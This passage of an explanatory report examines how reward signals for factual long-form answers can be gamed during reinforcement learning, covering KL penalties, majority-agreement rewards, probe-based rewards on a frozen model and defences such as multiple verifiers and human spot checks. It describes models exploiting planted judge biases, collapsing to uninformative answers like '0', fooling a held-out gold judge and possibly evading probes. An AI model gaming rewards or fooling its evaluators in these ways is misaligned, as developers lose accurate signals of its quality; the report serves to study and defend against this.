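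For factuality, this suggests that one faulty web page about Ilves is a minor problem, since the error it causes doesn't help the model in biographies of other people. A style of claim that passes on any subject is far more dangerous. Binary RAR has this weakness in principle, because it accepts invented details so obscure that no retrieved page contradicts them. The published run shows no sign that the model exploited this, since unsupported claims fell sharply in a separate test that required support.

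### Can a penalty keep the damage small?

The usual reply is that training doesn't go on forever. Developers can penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, refuse partial credit so that small tricks earn nothing, and stop training early. A flawed reward could then still do more good than harm.

The penalty's effect can be calculated. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift (the KL penalty), the best possible model satisfies:

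new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

The odds compare two kinds of answer, and the difference is between their average rewards. A small β allows large changes.

Now suppose an all-or-nothing verifier checks each claim separately and wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently. A fully true answer with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time, while one with five claims passes 90% of the time. The strict rule therefore favours short answers even when the long ones contain no errors. (Binary RAR judges the answer as a whole, so this is an illustration and not its error rate.)

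The table applies the formula to two cases. In the first, the model starts out giving only fully true answers, of which 10% have five claims and 90% have 30. In the second, all its answers have 30 claims, and half contain a fabrication, which the verifier always catches.

| β | Short answers (10% at the start) | Answers with a fabrication (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 14% |
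| 0.1 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A penalty strong enough to keep the answers long also preserves most of the fabrications, because it limits good and bad changes alike. The middle setting is a reasonable compromise, since fabrications fall by almost three quarters and most answers stay long. The penalty can therefore limit the damage, but the reward can still be gamed at every setting.

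The formula also describes the result of unlimited training, but real runs stop well before that. Chen and colleagues used weights of 0.001 and 0.003 for Binary RAR, at which the formula would permit almost any shift towards short answers. The limited number of updates and their rule for stopping early probably provided much of the protection against this. The test that produced uninformative answers used a weight of 0.001, but so did the main run of their larger model, so the safe value apparently varies between models.

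A short training run may end before the model learns to game the reward, but it is hard to know in advance how short the run must be. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The trained model exploited six of them, the earliest after 68 steps and the latest after 478. Stopping sooner also limits improvement. In the short reproduction of Meta's method, neither the answers nor the reward changed much.

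### Why agreement is a weak reward

A developer could avoid the verifier by sampling several of the model's answers to a question and rewarding those that match the majority. This needs no search engine or human labels, but it doesn't meet the condition that evidence should be independent of the model.

Suppose 18 of 20 sampled biographies give 1974 as the publication date of *Mosses of the Baltic*, and the true year is 1969. A reward for matching the majority answer reinforces the false date, so training makes it more common and the next majority larger. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Repeated sampling already misses errors that the model makes consistently,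 and this reward would create more of them.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small Qwen model was trained on science questions with a reward for agreement among its samples. After 846 steps, it answered "0" to a problem about dissolving sugar and to another about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the right answers, but "0" earned the full reward because every sample gave it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder case in competition mathematics, where agreement rose faster than in training with correct labels but accuracy did not keep pace.

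Self-agreement can still help for a while. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that raised a mathematics model's score on a competition test from 12.9 to 40.2. They report that every reward of this kind eventually collapsed in longer runs on larger sets of questions. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

According to Wilson and colleagues, the early gains occur because a model's wrong majority answers to different mathematics problems have little in common, so their effects largely cancel when training combines hundreds of problems in one update. In all five models they examined, majority labels and correct labels pointed the first update in the same direction, within the margin of error. But after 20 steps, training on correct labels had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard test from 74.7% to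 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels.

The approach looks less promising for long factual answers. Practice on one mathematics problem can improve the method a model uses on another, but a model can't work out when Ilves published her book by learning when other botanists published theirs. Wilson and colleagues also expect the approach to fail where many questions share a misconception. The reward might still teach a model to leave out details that vary from sample to sample, which would remove some fabrications along with true details such as Ilves's moss count.

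*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* includes a check against Wikipedia, so it doesn't rely only on the model agreeing with itself. Even a little outside evidence seems to help a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random.

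### Rewarding what a probe reads

A model's internal states can contain information about a claim's truth that its answers don't show. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this information as a reward to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

They first needed examples with labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly 5 million claims and checked each one twice with web search. About 65% were supported, 23% were not, and the rest were unsettled or received conflicting verdicts. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's internal states to imitate Gemini's judgments. Training proceeded as follows:

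1. The model writes a long answer.
2. One probe locates the checkable claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be fabricated.
3. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, the program asks the model in a separate prompt whether to keep, withdraw or correct the claim, and to write the text that does so.
4. A third probe scores corrections, and a fourth scores withdrawals. The program multiplies this score by the original model's judgments of whether the text is legible and substantive. The product is the reward.

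The headline 58% reduction in fabricated claims is for the whole system, with the probes running while the model writes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model by itself produced only 10% fewer fabricated claims. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the unfinished answer, which made the model more careful in what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without this training.

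The probes caught 56% of the trained model's fabrications. Of those, the system corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%. The gain did not come from saying less, since answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Gemini also graded the main results, so any consistent error it makes could have affected both the training labels and the final score, though the researchers audited samples by hand.

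With this method, computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web each time. Prasad and colleagues also found that when choosing among 256 attempts, the probes did almost 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections.

During training, the reward probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by rearranging its own internal states. It can only change the words, but some wordings might make the frozen copy register a false correction as true, a weakness that any verifier shares.

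Prasad and colleagues found no evidence of such evasion in 360 steps of training, though they concede that it's plausible with more. The probes also worked about as well for choosing corrections on the trained model's states as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the training had not disturbed the relevant information.

Other training may disturb a probe more. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe fixed before reinforcement learning could still read information that the trained model's answers no longer showed. But it also cites a study in which training rotated the direction a probe relies on, so only a refitted probe stayed accurate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) addresses the question most directly, as it sets out to test what a probe can still read after a model has trained against it.

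A probe also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If Gemma learned from its training text the wrong publication year for the book, 1974, its internal states may give little sign of the error, though probes do catch some errors that a model repeats consistently when asked the same question.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several different verifiers | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share, and more false rejections |
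| A judge kept out of training | Noticing that the reward and the quality have separated | Tricks that work on both judges |
| Human spot checks | Errors that every automatic verifier misses | Errors that people miss, and cost |
| Reward for abstention | Pressure to guess | Declining too often |
| Probes on a frozen model | The cost of checking | The frozen model's own misconceptions |

Several verifiers would be a powerful defence if their errors were independent, but in practice language models make many of the same mistakes. If two verifiers with independent errors each accepted 23% of false claims and rejected 12% of true ones, requiring both to accept a claim would let through only 5% of false claims, though it would also reject 23% of true ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. They found no study that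 had tested combinations of judges during reinforcement learning.

A judge not used in the reward can show when a rising score no longer means better answers. Meta's tests with different reward terms relied on this kind of comparison. But a trick learned against one judge may work on another. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to fool the separate "gold" judge meant to measure its real quality, reaching a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. Using the outside judge to choose which version of a model to release can also favor versions that exploit its errors, though far less than training against it for thousands of updates would.

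Egashira and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how often human checks might be needed. They replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to rescue runs that had stalled below full accuracy, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a complete collapse. Even then, the model usually kept using the trick and learned to combine it with correct answers.

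Human checkers would be an expensive substitute for that perfect verifier. Min and colleagues paid four dollars per answer. At that price, with 256 answers per step as in the experiment, checking one step in ten over 500 steps would cost about $51,000, and checking every second step would cost $256,000. People also miss errors, as the experts who checked research reports did. The result with labels for 20% of the problems suggests that the money would be better spent on selected answers, perhaps those whose scores have risen fastest, than on a random sample.

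Rewarding abstention addresses a different weakness, the pressure to guess. As with KnowRL, the reward for declining determines how sure a model must be before it should answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and declining *c*, that threshold is *c*. At *c* = 0 the model should always guess. Binary RAR in effect sets *c* to 1, so only the penalty for drift gives the model a reason to keep answering. A value in between would be better for short questions, if the developer can decide how many missing answers to accept to avoid one wrong one. In a long answer, the same choice arises for every claim, and the model can decline without saying so by leaving the claim out.
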